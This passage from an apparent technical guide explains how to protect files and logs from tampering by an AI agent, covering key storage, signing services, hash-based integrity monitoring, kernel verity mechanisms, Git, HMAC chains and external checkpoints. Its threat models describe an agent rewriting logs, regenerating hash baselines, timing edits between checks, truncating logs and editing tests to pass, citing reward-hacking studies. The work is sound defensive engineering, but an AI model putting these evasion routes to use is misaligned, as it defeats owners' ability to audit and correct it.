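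In *Re: A few comments on 'age'*, a reply to a critic, Valsorda (2019) writes that he and his colleague designed age as a confidentiality tool. He adds that it uses authenticated encryption because confidentiality requires it. Without authenticated encryption, an attacker could submit altered ciphertexts and learn about the plaintext from how the recipient's program reacts.

A file with several recipients has a further weakness. In GitHub's *Support public key authenticated encryption (sender authentication)*, a contributor warns that any recipient can recover the file's symmetric key and use it to encrypt new contents under the original header. To the other recipients, the new contents appear to come from the original sender. If the agent holds one of the private keys to read its own log, it can rewrite the log without the other recipients being able to tell.

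A signature made with a private key that the agent can't use would close this gap. The same contributor mentions that separate signing tools can provide one, but they have to check the whole archive before the recipient can safely use any part of it. For a log, signing entries one at a time is more practical. Another approach uses secret keys that change over time, so a machine taken over today no longer has yesterday's key. In either case, the protection depends on where the signing or authentication key is kept.

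### Places to keep a key

An agent can misuse a key by copying it or by getting another program to use it. For each place the key can be kept, the table gives the access level an agent normally needs to do each of these.

| Where the key is | The agent can copy it | The agent can have it used |
|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | Level 1 if the sandbox allows reading it, otherwise level 2 | Same as copying |
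| Memory of a running process | Often level 2, or level 3 if the process has its own account | Any level at which the process accepts the agent's requests |
| System keychain | Usually level 2 once unlocked | Usually level 2 once unlocked |
| Security chip or enclave | None of the four, unless the hardware has a flaw | Level 2 if the user's programs can call the chip, otherwise level 3 |
| Signing service on another machine | Level 4, if the agent's access extends to that machine | Any level with a connection and permission to call the service |
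| A person who unlocks it | Depends on where the key goes after unlocking | As soon as the person unlocks it |

#### Files, environment variables and memory

A key kept in a file is the easiest kind to set up and to steal. File permissions help only if the key belongs to another account, and then only up to level 2. The user can encrypt the key file with a password, but any program that uses the key without asking the user for the password must store it somewhere, and the agent may find it. Environment variables are no safer. A new process normally inherits the variables of the process that started it, so a key in the harness's environment can end up in every shell command that the agent runs, even in a sandbox.

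A secret also has to be impossible to look up or guess. METR reports that agents in the July 2026 incident reproduced HMAC-based test answers that used a default seed.

A program can read its key once at startup and then hold it only in memory. To get the key, the agent then has to read the program's memory. Operating systems vary in how much they restrict this between processes of the same user. Running the program under a separate account raises the requirement to level 3. Administrators can generally read the memory of any process. Keys in kernel memory are harder to reach, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, an attacker who can read arbitrary kernel memory can obtain every ordinary fscrypt key in use.

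#### Keychains and security chips

An operating system's keychain stores passwords and keys in encrypted form and usually unlocks when the user logs in. Systems differ in how well they stop one program from reading another's entries. macOS can tie an entry to particular programs and ask the user before giving it to others. Windows has a service that normally decrypts a stored secret for any program running under the user's account. On many Linux desktops, any of the user's programs can read the keychain once it is unlocked. A keychain therefore protects a key well from somebody who copies the disk, but much less well from an agent at level 2.

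A security chip or enclave is separate hardware that stores a key and uses it on data that programs send. The programs receive a signature or a decrypted block, but the key never leaves the hardware in a usable form. Some chips release or use a key only if the computer started with the expected software. This check stops an attacker who has replaced the operating system, but it usually doesn't stop an agent, because the agent runs on the expected software.

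fscrypt has an option to use keys that only the hardware can unwrap. With this option, an attacker with administrator rights can't take away the master key or the keys to file contents in a form that works after the machine has been switched off, but can still read all the unlocked files while it is running. According to the documentation, the option may help against an attacker who lacks the time or bandwidth to copy everything and plans to decrypt the rest later. Changing one invoice takes little time or bandwidth, so the option wouldn't stop an agent from doing it.

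#### A person with the key

The agent can't reach a key that a person keeps on a device disconnected from the machine, but there is a risk once the person uses it. If the bookkeeper types a password, it passes through the agent's machine, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that malicious software can record keystrokes or copy the key from memory after unlocking. A hardware token that signs once per button press keeps the key inside the device and limits the number of signatures. But most such tokens have no screen, so the bookkeeper has to trust the computer's description of what the token is about to sign.

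The owner also needs a spare copy of the key. Scarfone and colleagues point out that data may become unrecoverable when a key is lost or damaged. An agent that can delete the only copy can make a whole archive unreadable with one command, without opening any of the files. The spare has to be at least as hard for the agent to reach as the original.

### A service that signs anything

A separate signing service can keep the agent from stealing the key, but the agent may still be able to get altered files signed. The key stays on another machine where the agent has no account, and the agent can only submit data and receive a signature. If the service signs every invoice it receives, the agent can change an amount from 1,200 to 2,100, submit the altered invoice and get a valid signature, just as if it had the key.

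An agent that can misuse a signing service is still more limited than one that has copied the key. With a copied key, it can sign as many forgeries as it likes on any machine, and nobody will see it happen. With a service, it has to make a separate request for each forgery. The service can record the requests, limit their number and stop signing when somebody raises an alarm. It can also add the time from its own clock and a serial number from its own counter to whatever it signs. The agent then can't backdate a signature, and anyone who checks the time will see that the signature on an old invoice is new.

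A signing service can refuse a bad request only if it has a rule and enough information to apply it. Many signing services receive only the hash of a document, because a hash is short and keeps the contents private. A service that receives only the hash of an invoice can't tell whether the amount is 1,200 or 2,100. If it receives the whole invoice, it can compare the amount with the order or refuse to sign a second version of the same invoice. The order must come from a source that the agent can't edit, or the agent can change both the order and the invoice.

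*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that combines separate keys with rules of this kind. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no login credentials, and it holds the users' keys, the passwords for outside services and the rules about who may do what. The gateway encrypts sensitive data in its database with AES-GCM under its own master key. The agent can refer to a password by name, but the gateway makes the password available only for calls it has approved.

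Each message a user sends to the agent carries an HMAC made with that user's secret key. The HMAC covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway rejects a message if it has seen the nonce before or if the time is off by more than a set limit, 300 seconds by default. To use a tool, the agent has to name the latest verified message, and the gateway checks whether that user may make the call. Text on a web page that claims to come from the owner can't authorize a tool call, because its author can't make the owner's HMAC.

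Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. The models he evaluated fully refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded with any model. In a separate test with banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Kodathala designed the system himself and reported the results in a preprint. He tested attacks that the gateway was built to stop, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of attacks.

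According to the paper, if malicious text takes effect while the agent is working for a user who is allowed to make a change, only the limits on that user apply. For example, an agent working for a bookkeeper who may edit invoices can request those edits too. Anyone who takes over the gateway's machine defeats the whole design. Kodathala also found that location alone isn't enough. In tests with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

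### Edits by the agent itself

The protections in this section work best on files that the agent has no reason to change. The bookkeeper can encrypt last year's accounts and keep the key on another machine. She can also let the agent read a signed price list without giving it any way to get a new signature. The invoices that the agent is supposed to correct are harder to protect, because it needs to read the plaintext and save a new version.

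Suppose the invoices are encrypted with AES-GCM and a separate service holds the key. The agent asks for invoice 18, and the service checks the tag and returns the plaintext. The agent corrects the customer's address, but also changes the amount, and sends the new text back. The service picks a new nonce, raises the version number from 4 to 5, encrypts the invoice and computes a new tag. When the bookkeeper opens the file, the path matches, the version is current and the tag is valid, so these checks don't reveal the changed amount.

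The service could refuse to encrypt the new version, but then the agent couldn't correct the address either. To accept the corrected address and reject the changed amount, the service would need information about which amounts are right, and neither the key nor the tag contains it.

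## Detecting changed files with hashes and signed lists

File integrity monitoring finds changed files by comparing their current hashes with a list of earlier ones. When the agent saves an encrypted invoice, the encryption service computes a new tag, but the list of hashes changes only when its owner updates it. The agent's edits, including permitted ones, therefore show up as differences.

### The algorithm

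Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe an early program of this kind for Unix systems. AIDE, a newer open-source program, works in much the same way:

1. The owner chooses which files to watch.
2. The program hashes each file and writes its path, hash, size, permissions and dates to a list called the baseline.
3. The owner signs the baseline or moves it to a place where the agent can't change it.
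4. Later, the program hashes the files again and compares the results with the baseline.
5. It reports a path with a new hash as changed, a path that has disappeared as deleted, and a path missing from the baseline as added.
6. The owner either restores the old file or approves the change and updates the baseline.

Checking only a file's size and modification date can miss changes. An agent can change an amount from 1,200 to 2,100, which leaves the file the same length, and then set the modification date back.

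Short checksums are also too weak, unlike SHA-256. On an ordinary workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford could find a changed version of the login program with the same length and the same 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds. Matching a 32-bit checksum took four hours, and a modern computer is far faster.

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not what it contained before. Kim and Spafford considered keeping full copies of files, which would show the exact change but could double the storage needed.

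### Protecting the baseline and the checker

If the bookkeeper keeps an unsigned baseline list of hashes in the same folder as the invoices, the agent can change invoice 18, hash the new version and replace the old hash in the list. The next check will then find no difference. This takes two or three ordinary commands and may not be malicious. An agent told to fix a failing check might regenerate the list to make the error go away.

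A signature prevents this as long as the agent can't use the signing key. According to Debian's *TRIPWIRE(8)*, the manual page for the open-source version, Tripwire signs the baseline when creating it and asks for a passphrase before updating it. The user can also include the passphrase in the command, which is convenient in scripts but risky, because the agent may be able to read the script and because Linux by default lets every user see the command lines of running programs.

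The original Tripwire did not sign or encrypt its baseline, because nobody would be there to type in a key when the check ran at 3 a.m. Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the baseline on a write-protected disk or on a server with strict limits on who can log in.

The agent may also be able to tamper with the checking program, for example by replacing it with a script that always prints "no changes" or by editing its configuration to skip a folder. Kim and Spafford made Tripwire independent of other programs because a checker that calls a separate comparison tool is only as trustworthy as that tool. *The AIDE manual* (Lehti, Haber and colleagues) advises keeping the program, its configuration and the baseline on read-only media that are accessible only during the check. An intruder who can read the configuration learns which folders the program ignores and can hide files there.

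The agent's level of access determines where the owner must keep the checker and baseline. At level 1, where the agent can write only in its working folder, they can be anywhere outside that folder. At level 2, they need to belong to a different user account. At level 3, the agent can interfere with the operating system, so even a genuine checker may receive a file's original contents while other programs receive the altered ones. The owner then has to examine the disk from another machine or start the computer from a trusted medium.

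AIDE can also compare lists on a central machine. Each monitored machine hashes its own files, and the owner moves the resulting lists to the central machine. This protects the baseline and the comparison, but an agent that has replaced AIDE on a monitored machine can still supply false hashes.

A checker can also be useless without any tampering. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a plan that called for 240 files, each matching a hash recorded earlier. The checker instead loaded text from an archive and hashed it twice, using the first result as the expected value, so the two hashes always matched, whatever had happened to the files. The expected hash has to come from a record made before the check, and the other hash from the file actually in use.

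### Changes between two checks

A periodic check detects only changes that are present when it runs. Suppose it runs hourly, on the hour. The agent puts a different bank account number into the invoice template, sends some invoices and restores the template after five minutes. The check detects this only if the agent makes the change in the last five minutes before the hour. If the agent acts at a random time, the probability of detection is 5/60, or about 8%.

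Checks every T minutes catch a change that lasts d minutes with probability d/T, or with certainty if d is at least T. If checks run hourly and the agent makes ten five-minute changes at independent random moments, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (55/60)¹⁰, or about 58%.

An agent that can read the schedule is less likely to be caught if it starts just after a check. Running each hour's check at an unpredictable minute brings the chance of detection back to about 8%, unless the agent can see the checker start and quickly restore the file. More frequent checks also raise the chance of detection but take more computing time. Kim and Spafford suggested comparing quick 32-bit checksums every hour and stronger hashes once a day, but an attacker could craft a change that the hourly check would miss.

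For agents, the interval between checks can also be a number of steps. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agent harnesses, saves the state of the file system every three steps. If an agent makes changes at random steps and undoes each one in the next step, comparing these saved states would miss two-thirds of the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a file system that shows the effects of each command. But a single command can alter a file, use it and restore it, so comparing the file before and after the command would show no change.

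### Checks while programs use the files

The Linux kernel has several mechanisms that check data when a program reads it, which removes the interval between checks. They differ in how they treat an ordinary edit by a program with write permission.

| Mechanism | What it checks | What happens to an ordinary edit |
|---|---|---|
| fs-verity | Blocks of a single file | The kernel refuses it |
| dm-verity | Blocks of a whole disk or partition | The kernel refuses it |
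| dm-integrity | Sectors of a writable disk | The kernel accepts it and computes a new tag |
| IMA with stored hashes | Whole files | The kernel accepts it and stores a new hash |
| IMA with signatures | Whole files | The kernel refuses it, or refuses to open the file afterwards |

#### Hash trees for files that never change

Hashing a whole large file at every read would be slow. A hash tree lets the kernel check one part at a time. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 32,768 data blocks of 4,096 bytes each, or 128 MiB. The setup program hashes every block with SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into one block, and the hashes of all the data fill 256 blocks. The program then hashes those 256 blocks, and the results fill two more blocks. The hashes of these two go into a single root block, whose hash is the root hash.

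To check one data block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the hash block above it. It then checks that hash block the same way, and continues up to the root hash. In the example, this takes four hash computations instead of 32,768, and fewer if the kernel has recently verified some of the hash blocks. If any comparison fails, the read fails.

To avoid detection, an agent that changes a data block directly on the disk would have to change every hash above it in the hash tree, including the root hash. dm-verity therefore needs the correct root hash from a source the agent can't influence, because an administrator-level agent might otherwise set up a different disk with its own valid tree. One option makes dm-verity check each data block only the first time it is read, which reduces work but misses changes made while the system is running.

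fs-verity builds the same kind of tree for a single file on an otherwise writable disk. Once it is active, nobody can open the file for writing, even with the usual permissions. But the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page states that users can still rename or delete the file. The agent can therefore copy the price list, change a price, turn on fs-verity for the copy and give it the original's name. Every read succeeds, because the new file matches its own new tree.

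The replacement has a different digest, which fs-verity derives from the file's root hash and size. A trusted program must get this digest from the kernel and compare it with a signed value before using the file. It must also reject any file without fs-verity turned on, or the agent could substitute an ordinary file.

#### Tags for writable disks

Hash trees work badly with frequent writes, because each write changes every hash on the path to the root, and a crash halfway through could leave the data and the tree inconsistent. dm-integrity avoids updating a tree by giving each sector its own tag. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page, it normally writes the data and the tag to a journal before writing them to their final location, so that a crash can't leave them mismatched. Writing everything twice halves the write speed.

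Tags computed with a simple checksum reveal accidental damage. Tags computed with an HMAC also reveal changes by someone who alters the disk without the key, for example after removing the disk from the computer. Neither kind reveals an edit the agent makes to an invoice through the file system, because the kernel computes a correct new tag for the changed data, just as disk encryption encrypts that data with the correct key.

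dm-integrity also has no root hash covering the whole disk. Somebody with access to the raw disk could put back an old sector together with its old tag, and the two would still match.

#### Kernel measurement with IMA and EVM

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files when programs access them, following rules the administrator sets. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* page, IMA can add the hashes to the system's audit log, refuse access to a file whose hash or signature is wrong, or record the hashes in a measurement list for another machine to check.

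IMA also feeds each new hash in the measurement list into a register in the computer's security chip. The chip signs the register's value, and the other machine can use the signed value to check that nobody has altered the list. Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* says that IMA keeps the measured values in kernel memory, where users can't modify them. The measurements show which files the machine used, but somebody still has to compare them with a list of approved values.

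When IMA checks files locally to decide whether to allow access, a signature can expose an agent's edit that a stored hash would miss. If the rules let a program edit the file, IMA updates the stored hash after the program closes it, so the edit passes the next check. IMA can't renew a signature this way if the private key is kept on another machine, as the IMA documentation recommends.

The Extended Verification Module (EVM) uses an HMAC or a signature to protect the information attached to a file, including its owner, permissions and IMA hash. The HMAC protects only against changes made while the system is off, because the running kernel renews it after permitted changes. Neither IMA's local check nor EVM covers the file's name, so a renamed file still passes. The IMA documentation gives the example of renaming mv, which moves files, to rm, the name of the program that deletes them.

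### Version control

Programmers often rely on Git, the usual version control system, to show what an agent has changed. Git stores each saved version of a project as a commit. A commit contains a hash that covers all the files and their names, along with the hash of the previous commit. Changing a file in an old commit therefore changes that commit's hash and the hashes of all later commits.

This doesn't stop an agent from rewriting the history, because Git's hashes need no key. The agent can change the old file and have Git rebuild every later commit, and Git's integrity check will find no errors in the new history. Somebody with an independent copy of the old history can see that the commits no longer match. The hash of the latest commit is enough to detect the change, so the bookkeeper could write it down each evening and check the next day that the history still contains it. She would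 need the full copy to recover the old files.

A copy on a server serves the same purpose if the server blocks attempts to replace existing history and the agent can't change that setting. Codex's default sandbox also prevents rewriting by making the local history read-only, but only while the sandbox is on.

Git can also miss changes in the current files. The agent can mark a file so that Git assumes it hasn't changed, and `git status` then leaves it out. The agent can also add a new file to the list of files that Git ignores. Git's history doesn't record a change that the agent makes and undoes between two commits.

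### Rollback and version counters

Suppose the bookkeeper signs a new baseline every month. In October, the agent replaces the customer list with September's version. A check against October's baseline finds the difference, but if the agent also restores September's signed baseline, the check finds no difference.

A version counter prevents this:

1. The bookkeeper gives each baseline a number that the signature covers. September's baseline is number 41 and October's is number 42.
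2. When she approves a baseline, she also stores its number where the agent can't write, for instance on another machine.
3. The checker verifies the signature and then compares the baseline's number with the stored one.
4. It rejects number 41, because the stored number is 42.

Some security chips have a counter that suits this purpose, because it can only go up and even an administrator can't reverse it. The checker also shouldn't rely only on the highest number it has seen, because an agent that withholds baseline 42 from the start could keep presenting 41, and the checker would accept it.

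If the bookkeeper wants September's customer list back, she restores it and signs a new baseline, number 43, which contains the old hash. The counter makes it possible to tell a deliberate return to an old version from one that nobody approved.

An outside verifier for IMA can similarly detect that a machine is running approved but outdated software, if the verifier's own list shows which version is current.

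### Files that should stay the same

Integrity monitoring reports too many changes when it covers files that are supposed to change. If the agent corrects addresses in 200 invoices and also changes the amount in one of them, the report lists 200 changed files but doesn't show which one has the wrong amount. Finding it requires reviewing the edits themselves.

Kim and Spafford warned, long before there were AI agents, that administrators would miss important changes in long reports full of harmless ones. Lehti and colleagues recommend leaving out files that change often, including those in users' home directories, where agents do much of their work. AIDE's usual settings may therefore protect the operating system well but ignore the project folder completely.

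A better approach is to monitor the files that the agent needs but has no reason to edit. For a coding agent, these include the tests, the configuration and its standing instructions. For the bookkeeper's agent, they include the price list and last year's accounts. If she keeps these files in a separate folder, almost any change in that folder is worth checking.

Test files are an obvious choice to monitor because an agent can pass tests by changing them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could edit the test files or write the expected answers directly into their programs. The researchers used hidden tests, a language model judge and edit detection on the test files, and saw both Codex and Claude Code cheat explicitly. They found the judge highly effective in clear cases. Edit detection can reveal altered tests,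 but it misses answers written into the program because the test files stay unchanged.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes a stricter set-up as one of its defences. The program that grades the agent runs outside the sandbox, the harness and task specifications are on protected storage, and any change to them raises an alert.

The list can also include the agent's own components. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) compares the expected and actual SHA-256 hashes of an agent's model, standing instructions, tool descriptions and other parts. It first puts the data into a standard format so that a harmless change in the order of the settings doesn't change the hash. This check can find a replaced component even when the agent's answers still look normal.

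Some important changes don't affect any monitored file. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts killing a service or changing an environment variable without authorisation as violations of an agent's environment, along with edits to the test harness. A changed variable can make the computer run a different program without altering the original file. Reading a file doesn't change its hash either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a build script that reads a user's login key and changes the shell's settings. A baseline that covers those settings would reveal the change, but not the theft of the key.

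Even stable files need occasional updates, and the owner should approve each one. Lehti and colleagues advise against replacing the baseline automatically. If a script accepts all differences every night, a change the agent makes in the afternoon becomes part of the baseline by morning.

Logs are harder to monitor with hashes because every new entry changes the hash, even if the old entries haven't been altered. Tripwire has a setting for growing logs that ignores changes to the hash and increases in size. An agent can therefore change 1,200 to 2,100 in an old entry without causing an alert, since the file doesn't get shorter.

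## Logs in which later edits show

The logging program can compute a hash for each entry, rather than one for the whole log, and include the previous entry's hash in the calculation, much as Git does with commits. The log can then keep growing, while a change to an old entry breaks its link to the next one. Haber and Stornetta first linked hashes this way to time-stamp documents, according to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a newer system for recording agents' runs.

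### Hash chains

Each entry in a hash chain has a number i, a text mᵢ and a hash hᵢ. The logging program computes the hash as

hᵢ = H(i, mᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. For the first entry, it uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros, as h₀. Three entries about the bookkeeper's agent might look like this:

| i | Text mᵢ | Hash hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened invoice 18 | h₁ = H(1, m₁, h₀) |
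| 2 | Changed the amount from 1,200 to 2,100 | h₂ = H(2, m₂, h₁) |
| 3 | Emailed invoice 18 to the customer | h₃ = H(3, m₃, h₂) |

Suppose the agent rewrites entry 2 as "Corrected the customer's address" and leaves h₂ as it is. A checker who recomputes h₂ from the new text gets a different value. If the agent replaces h₂ too, entry 2 passes the check, but entry 3 fails because h₃ was computed from the old h₂. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 makes the check fail for the same reason.

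*AuditWeave* (2026), which describes such a log for AI-assisted work with data, tested edits, swaps, deletions and insertions 500 times each. The checker detected all 2,000 changes. The paper says this result follows from how a hash chain works, so the test only confirms that the program implements one correctly.

The program also needs an unambiguous way to turn an entry into bytes. If it joins the number and the text directly, entry 1 with the text "12 files deleted" and entry 11 with the text "2 files deleted" both become "112 files deleted". In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) treats a fixed format as a security matter, because two programs might otherwise compute different hashes for the same event.

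Like Git's history, a plain hash chain uses no key, so the agent can also recompute h₃ from the new h₂, and every entry then passes the check. This takes only seconds, even for a log with a million entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, states this limit for its own log. The chain reveals accidental damage and changes by people without special access, but anyone who controls the storage can rewrite the log from any point onward.

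### Adding a secret key

An HMAC chain prevents the agent from recomputing the links, provided that it doesn't have the key K. The program replaces each hash with a tag

tᵢ = HMAC(K, (i, mᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)).

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) uses such a chain for an autonomous agent's log and gives a short proof that it works. Suppose somebody without the key presents an altered log that passes the check, and entry 7 is the first that differs from the original. The tag of entry 6 is still genuine, so the tag of entry 7 must be a valid HMAC for an input that the logging program never processed. The attacker has therefore forged an HMAC, which nobody knows how to do without the key. The same argument covers reordered entries, but not entries missing from the end.

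Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested an HMAC chain that stores people's signed decisions about whether a halted agent may continue. The test used logs of ten entries and five kinds of tampering, with 100 trials each:

- changing a field in a middle entry;
- deleting the middle entry;
- swapping the first two entries;
- replacing a tag with random characters;
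- forging the first entry's tag and copying the forged tag into the second entry's link.

The check detected all 500 changes, but Fernandez assumed an attacker without the key. An attacker with the key could compute correct tags for the whole log, and the check would not detect the changes. Because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the attacker has the key, the number of trials adds little. The test also did not include deleting the last entries, which requires no key.

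#### A key in the home folder

Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, creates such a key on first use. By default, it stores the key in a file in the user's home folder, outside the folder with the log. Its manual *HMAC-chained audit log* explains that an attacker who can write to the log should not also be able to read the key. Bernstein does not start if other accounts can read the key file.

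This separation protects the log from an attacker who can write only in the log folder, or who uses a different account. But if the agents run under the account that owns the key file, an agent at level 2 can read the key and write to the log. It can then change an old entry and recompute all the later tags so that the log still passes Bernstein's check. A company can keep the master copy of the key in a separate vault, but Bernstein still reads the key from a local file, because a request to the vault for every entry would slow down logging.

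Bernstein can also compute a combined hash, called a seal, over all the daily log files. It doesn't seal a log with a broken chain, so that a new seal can't hide an earlier change. However, an agent with the key can change the log without breaking the chain, and Bernstein stores the seal in a subfolder of the log folder, where the agent can replace it.

A check can fail even when the log hasn't been tampered with, because changing the key without starting a new chain makes all the old tags fail. The manual recommends checking the chain every 15 minutes and warns against repairing it by recomputing the tags, since this would destroy the evidence.

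### Keys that change after every entry

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a stolen key is no use for forging earlier entries. The logging machine starts with a random key K₀ and gives a copy to a trusted machine. It still computes a plain hash chain, but also adds a tag to each entry, tᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ). After writing the entry, it computes the next key,

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ),

and erases the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after entry 500. The only key left there is K₅₀₁. To change entry 300, the intruder would need new tags for entries 300 to 500, which require keys K₃₀₀ to K₅₀₀. Computing those keys from K₅₀₁ would mean reversing the hash function. The trusted machine can check all the tags because it has K₀ and can compute every later key from it.

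The scheme also encrypts each entry with a separate key derived from Kᵢ. The trusted machine can give an auditor the encryption keys for certain entries, which let the auditor read those entries but not compute new tags.

Anyone who steals K₀ from the trusted machine can forge the entire log. Schneier and Kelsey describe a variation for cases where that machine is not fully trustworthy. The logging machine sends it the number of the log's final entry, N, in advance. The trusted machine computes K_N and the encryption keys, then deletes K₀. It can still check the final tag, which covers the whole chain, but an intruder there can't compute the keys needed to alter earlier entries.

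#### An agent that is present from the start

The scheme assumes that the machine is safe for some time before the intrusion. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, similarly assumes that no attacker has administrator rights when their logging system, WinSeal, begins logging or during the next few seconds. A server that starts before anyone has broken into it can meet this condition.

If the harness writes the log and the agent runs under the same account, the agent may be able to read the current key at its first tool call. By then the harness may have written two entries, the start of the session and the user's request, and erased their keys. The agent can copy the third key, K₃, compute every key after it, and forge every entry except the first two, which record nothing the agent did.

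Keys that change over time still help in two situations. First, an agent may work normally for 200 entries and then read a malicious instruction on a web page. If nothing saved the earlier keys, the agent can't rewrite those 200 entries undetected. Second, the logging program may run under a separate account, which keeps the key out of the agent's reach at level 2. If the agent later obtains administrator rights, as one did in training at OpenAI, it gets only the current key.

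#### Entries just before a takeover

The last entries before a takeover are especially valuable because they may show how the intruder got in. In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues criticise schemes that save time by changing the key less often. If the key changes after every 100 entries and the intruder arrives after entry 560, the key for entries 501 to 560 is still on the machine, so the intruder can forge all 60.

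Entries are also vulnerable while the operating system holds them in memory, before the logging program protects them. Mishra and Sekar tested attacks on three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all of them gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds. Some logging systems hold entries for about 100 milliseconds or longer. Until these entries have tags, an intruder can alter them without trace.

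WinSeal therefore computes the tag in the kernel. Earlier systems did this too, but they computed tags one after another, which slowed down computers with several processor cores. WinSeal gives each entry a unique sequence number and a key that depends on this number, so the cores can compute tags in parallel. In the paper's tests, this added 5.5% to the running time. The design also lets an auditor check later entries when the system has dropped one under heavy load. The auditor can see that a number is missing, but may not be able to tell whether the entry was dropped or deleted.

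### Cutting off the end

An agent can delete the last 40 entries of a 500-entry log without breaking the chain. Entry 460 still links to entry 459, and so on back to the first. *BioFirewall* notes that removing entries from the end of a valid chain always leaves a valid chain. The agent doesn't need the key, because the remaining tags are genuine.

The deletion may show if the harness is still running. Bernstein, for example, keeps the latest tag in memory, so the next entry it writes would refer to the deleted entry 500. The agent can avoid this by waiting until the session ends. If a harness reads the latest tag from the file when it starts, the agent could also stop the harness, shorten the log and restart it.

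An auditor can detect a shortened log by knowing how long it should be. *BioFirewall* lets the auditor supply the expected number of entries and the latest hash, both from outside the log.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a program that finishes normally writes a closing entry with the current time and then erases the last key. An intruder who arrives afterwards can't remove the last 40 entries and write a new closing entry after entry 460, because the key for the new entry no longer exists. A missing closing entry is suspicious, but it may only mean that the program crashed.

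Regular entries written while the program runs help an auditor detect that the end of a log was deleted. If the harness writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, a log that stops at 14:05 is too short for a session that ended at 15:00. The auditor must know from another source when the session ended. An agent with the current key can replace deleted entries with forged ones, unless the keys change and the agent lacks the old ones.

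To hide the deletion of a whole log, the agent has to make it look as if the log never existed. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine has already received an opening message with the log's identifier and is due to receive the log later.

### Checkpoints with an outside party

A checkpoint is the latest hash of the log, stored with someone outside the agent's control. For the log with three entries, the harness stores h₃ and the entry count, 3. If the agent rewrites entry 2 and recomputes the rest of the chain, the log's last hash no longer matches the stored h₃, which reveals the change. This works with a plain hash chain, so the harness needs no secret key to protect entries that a checkpoint covers.

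*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security system for robots controlled by language models, defines this protection as a game. The attacker receives the complete log and may change, delete, insert or reorder entries, or cut off the end. The attacker wins if the altered log still matches the original checkpoint, which requires finding two different inputs with the same hash.

#### The exposure window

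Entries written after the last checkpoint have no such protection. If a program writes r entries a second and deposits a checkpoint every T seconds, as many as r × T entries can be exposed. Suppose a server that runs many agents writes 50 entries a second and deposits a checkpoint every minute. Just before the next checkpoint, somebody with write access can rewrite up to

50 × 60 = 3,000

entries in a plain chain without anyone noticing. If the attack comes at a random moment, the average is 1,500.

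An agent with constant access can act just after a checkpoint and rewrite the log entry for that action before the next checkpoint. It can repeat this every minute, and all the checkpoints will match the forged log. Checkpoints therefore preserve whatever the log contains when the harness deposits them, which the agent may already have rewritten.

*Safety Does Not Compose* uses one checkpoint for each pass through the agent's loop, so at most one pass is exposed to undetected truncation. A harness could also log each command and deposit a checkpoint before running it. The command then couldn't remove its own entry without leaving a mismatch, but the agent would have to wait for the outside party to confirm the deposit. Brömme suggests immediate checkpoints for events such as approvals and data transfers, and regular batches for routine messages.

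An agent may also try to prevent checkpoints by blocking the network connection. Somebody has to notice when an expected checkpoint is missing, because each missed one lengthens the time in which the agent can change the log undetected.

#### Who keeps the checkpoint

A timestamp service receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs both. The signature proves that the log existed in that form by that time. The owner usually keeps the signed result, so an agent could delete it, rewrite the log and request a new timestamp. The new timestamp would show a later time, but an auditor would notice the replacement only if they had an old copy or a schedule of when timestamps should exist.

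A transparency log is a public list whose operator should only add entries. Websites' security certificates already go into such logs. A dishonest operator could show different versions of the list to different people, so NovaFabric's design uses witnesses, independent parties that sign each checkpoint of the list before anyone accepts it.

A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many computers, so users don't have to trust any single operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) deposits only a 32-byte hash and a reference to the previous hash on the blockchain, which therefore reveals nothing about the log entries. If somebody later deposits a conflicting hash for the same part of the log, the first hash counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour.

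The table shows how the number of entries per checkpoint affects costs and exposure, calculated for 100,000 entries written at one per second. The costs are based on measurements of the computing work that the blockchain charges for, but the prices are assumed. The cheaper option is a network that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum.

| Entries per checkpoint | Longest exposure | Number of checkpoints | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network |
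|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when two organisations may have a dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral party. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough. The bookkeeper could also have the harness email the latest hash to her accountant, as long as the agent can't delete messages from the accountant's mailbox.

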